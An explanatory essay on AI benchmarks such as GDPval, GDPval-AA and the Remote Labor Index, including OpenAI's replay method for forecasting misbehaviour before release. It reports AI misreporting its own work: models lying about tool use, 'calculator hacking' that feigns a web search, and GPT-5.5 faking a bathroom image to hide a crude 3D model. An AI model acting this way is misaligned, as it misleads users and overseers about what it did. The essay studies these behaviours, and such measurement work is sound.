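When a ranking averages many tests, adding a weak model can change the order of the leaders. AI graders also cannot replace people in testing frontier models. Hardt argues that when the model under test is at least as good as the grader, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

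A ranking can also hold up in live use without showing what ability the test measures. *Measuring what Matters*, the 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, warns that weak links between tasks and the ability they are meant to represent can misdirect research and policy. CursorBench is strongly linked to the work of Cursor's own engineers, but less so to "real-world software engineering", the Composer 2 report's description, because other companies have different code and habits.

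### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI has tried to predict rates as well as rankings, though for misbehaviour rather than success. It takes conversations that users had with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders count how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the rates.

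OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts for its GPT-5 models were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be about 7 or 15. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, also compares the replays with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the usual test 7 times.

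The replays did less well against a simple forecast that nothing would change. OpenAI fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the live results. They beat the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories but were no better on average, partly because many rates hardly moved. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

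Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the real product; changes in what users asked mattered less. If the test had copied the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Agents are harder to replay because a new model may run commands that the old one never tried, and letting an untested model change live systems is risky. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had the original code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, a third model asked to identify the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those resources, it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

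Privacy rules limit which conversations OpenAI can replay. It used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from people who allow their data to be used to improve models, after software had removed identifying details. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts and API traffic, and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how the models behave on the work that companies give them.

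Outsiders cannot repeat the study because the conversations are private. OpenAI tried the public WildChat collection as a substitute, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI notes that people who agreed to share their chats may have avoided more sensitive uses in them. Even with its own data, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

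## Tests made of paid work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index measure how much economically valuable work AI can do. Their tasks come from paid work in many fields, while CursorBench's come from one company's work. Papers on both came out in October 2025 and reported very different scores for GPT-5. Experts preferred its work to a professional's in 39.0% of comparisons on GDPval, while it completed 1.7% of projects on the Remote Labor Index to the required standard.

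### GDPval: a model's work against a professional's

To choose GDPval's tasks, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). In each sector, it picked the occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

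Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product. One example in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* asks for a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing where every microphone, amplifier and monitor goes. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation.

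To grade a model, another expert from the same occupation reads the request and ranks the unlabelled products. Each comparison takes over an hour. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the 2025 paper, with 47.6% wins or ties. The paper defines GPT-5's 39.0% as wins only. The experts could sometimes guess which product came from a model, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Two experts who graded the same product agreed 71% of the time.

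GDPval has the same number of tasks for every occupation, regardless of how many people work in it or how often they do such tasks. A score of 47.6% therefore doesn't mean that a model could do 47.6% of the work behind the $3 trillion.

### The Remote Labor Index: finished projects for a client

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI bought samples of past projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, for an average of $41 each. They added some work from other sources, for a total of 240 projects in fields including architecture, product design, animation and game development. An agent gets the brief and the input files and has to deliver the complete project.

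Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. A project counts as automated if most of them judge that the agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent in 2025, Manus, automated 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. GPT-5 automated about four, and these were cheaper than average, making up only 0.8% of the value of all the projects.

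Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of products would agree 94.2% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The researchers rechecked the accepted products, which guards against scores that are too high but not against wrong rejections.

### Why GPT-5 scored 39.0% and 1.7%

| | GDPval (public tasks) | Remote Labor Index |
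|---|---|---|
| Median time for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Median value | $175 | $200 |
| Typical products | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Time to judge one comparison | Over an hour | 11 minutes |
| Standard | Expert prefers it to a professional's work | As good as a freelancer's, and a client would accept it |

The different standards do not explain the gap between the two tests. Preference is usually the harder standard, because a product can be worse than a professional's and still be usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the GPT-5 products that had lost, the experts rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic and 23% as better than the professional's, and the remaining 48% or so were acceptable but weaker. If all the winning products were usable too, about 82% of GPT-5's work on GDPval was usable, so applying an acceptance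 standard to GDPval would have widened the gap.

The Remote Labor Index also departs from a pure acceptance standard, because its scale has no clear place for work that is somewhat worse than the freelancer's but that a client would still accept. Evaluators may therefore reject some work that a real client would take, although many of the products have obvious faults and a client would probably reject those too.

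Task length probably explains little. GPT-5 and the other models won less often on longer GDPval tasks, but in newer results from the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer. Agents took minutes to do some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

The files and software are a more likely cause. An agent that makes an animation has to control several programs, keep characters consistent between scenes, and watch the result to find mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues found corrupted files in 17.6% of the agents' products and missing parts in 35.7%. In one kind of failure, a video lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. On GDPval, over half of GPT-5's PDFs also contained stray black squares. A prompt that made it check its own pages removed the squares and raised its win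 rate by 5 points.

GDPval also gives the model more guidance. Its requests often specify where to find the data and how to format the product. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Briefs in the Remote Labor Index can give much less detail. One asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplies only the voice-over.

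### The rise to 15.8%

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The previous best was 4.2%. Inbenta's *AI Agents Now Automate 1 in 6 Freelance Jobs* (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 16.1% on 9 July, a difference of less than one project.

The protocol had changed along with the models. The agents now ran in Claude Code or Codex, on a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, for up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each product as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this loop improves results, but it reports no scores without the loop and none for older models in the new set-up. The harness had affected scores before.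 GPT-5 scored 1.7% in a command-line harness and 0.8% in one that let it operate a desktop.

Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore comes from a better protocol. The difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is better evidence of model progress, because both ran in Claude Code. But the budget per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for Opus 4.8, to allow for Fable 5's higher price per token.

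These budgets are large compared with what the freelancers charged, which averaged $633 per project. At that price, a client who tried Fable 5 on every project would save about $100 per project in fees, assuming it succeeded on projects of average price, but would lose money if the agent spent its full $150. The Center for AI Safety does not report what the runs cost.

### GDPval-AA: the same tasks with AI judges

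Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs the 220 public tasks from OpenAI's GDPval under the name GDPval-AA, but with a different harness and grader. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, every model works in the firm's own harness, with web search, a command line and up to 250 turns. An AI judge then compares two models' outputs without being told which model made each one. Artificial Analysis turns the results into ratings using Elo, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

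These ratings depend on the version of the test. The test originally used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 led with 1428 points, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. On 16 June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 2, with a panel of judges, 250 turns instead of 100, and a scale that set human performance at 1000. Claude Fable 5 led this version with 1818 points.

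Fable 5 is newer and may well be better, but the difference between 1428 and 1818 does not measure how much better. An Elo rating is meaningful only relative to other ratings on the same scale, and the judges and turn limit had also changed.

Three models have scores on both GDPval-AA version 2 and the Remote Labor Index. The middle column shows each model's expected win rate against the human baseline, calculated from its rating with the usual Elo formula.

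| Model | GDPval-AA v2 | Implied wins against people | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1818 | 99% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1638 | 98% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1531 | 96% | 6.3% |

The three models rank in the same order on both tests, although this would happen by chance one time in six. But the two tests imply very different levels of ability. A company that read only the GDPval-AA ratings might conclude that Fable 5 does almost everything better than a professional, but on the Remote Labor Index it failed to match a freelancer on five projects out of six.

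The AI judges may be part of the reason. The Center for AI Safety built its own AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. On newer models, its scores were far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file. The judges in GDPval-AA receive documents as text and images, so they could also miss faults that only appear when someone uses the file.

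OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval had similar problems. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less than experts agreed with each other, and it was least reliable on OpenAI's own stronger models. AI judges may still be good enough for ranking models, since the Center for AI Safety's judge produced nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.90).

Artificial Analysis has since changed the scale twice more. On 4 September, it announced new sampling and a new anchor (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and version 2.1 now fixes one DeepSeek model at 1600 instead of fixing people at 1000. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the current table with 1866, but this rating cannot be compared with Fable 5's 1818 from June. Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro are within 10 points of Opus 5.5, and each rating has a margin of about 26, so the order of the top three may be due to chance.

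### What a company could predict

GDPval is the more relevant test for a company whose staff write reports and build spreadsheets, and who would check a model's work before using it. The win rate is still not the share of time they would save. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time for a task as

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time an expert needs to review the result, w is the win rate, and H is the time the expert would take without AI. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the expert, but the expert would save only 11% of the time.

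With these figures, a model has to win at least 28% of the time to save any time, because below that rate reviewing its work takes longer than its wins save. GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down. The formula underestimates the benefit by assuming that the expert starts again after every loss, since about half of GPT-5's losing products were acceptable. It also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses, which makes the benefit look larger. A company can learn more by putting its own review times and success rates into the formula than from either published score.

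The Remote Labor Index is more relevant to a company that buys finished designs, videos or 3D models and wants to replace the freelancer entirely. Results differ widely between kinds of work. Even the 2025 agents matched people on some sound editing, logos and interactive charts, so a company that mostly needs charts could do much better than the 15.8% average.

Both tests leave out work that depends on talking to other people. GDPval also excludes tasks that need proprietary software or unwritten knowledge, and the Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and most back-end programming. Neither score can be used to predict how work such as client meetings will change.

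### Do the scores track the market?

Neither paper compares its scores with later adoption or earnings, and GDPval's time savings are calculated, because nobody timed experts working with the models. Some indirect evidence comes from a working paper by Siddiq and Zhang on 2.26 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to early 2026, summarised in SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. A freelancer's education, history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one.

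Small jobs have declined most. Upwork said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, according to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms. The article also cites figures from the data company Vollna showing that writing jobs on Upwork fell by 32% and translation jobs by 20% in 2025. Entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, but the whole market also fell by 19.1%, so AI is probably not the only cause.

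The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200, well within the range that Upwork described. But the best agent was completing only 2.5% of projects during much of the fall, so the index would have been little help in predicting it. Clients may have used a chatbot to write or translate the text themselves and accepted a rougher result, which doesn't require an agent that can match a freelancer on a whole project. GDPval's higher scores fit this pattern better, although this explanation was formed after the fact.

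AI has also created work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies benefit from that conclusion. Still, a model's ability to do a job does not determine how much people will spend on such jobs.

The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* presents the Remote Labor Index alongside more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. Both numbers have grown, but the count of job cuts depends on how companies explain their layoffs, and many of the jobs may have little in common with freelance design. A better test would compare agents' success in each Upwork category with later changes in contracts and pay in that category. The index already uses Upwork's categories, but it has only about ten projects in each, too few to measure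 success in most of them with any precision.
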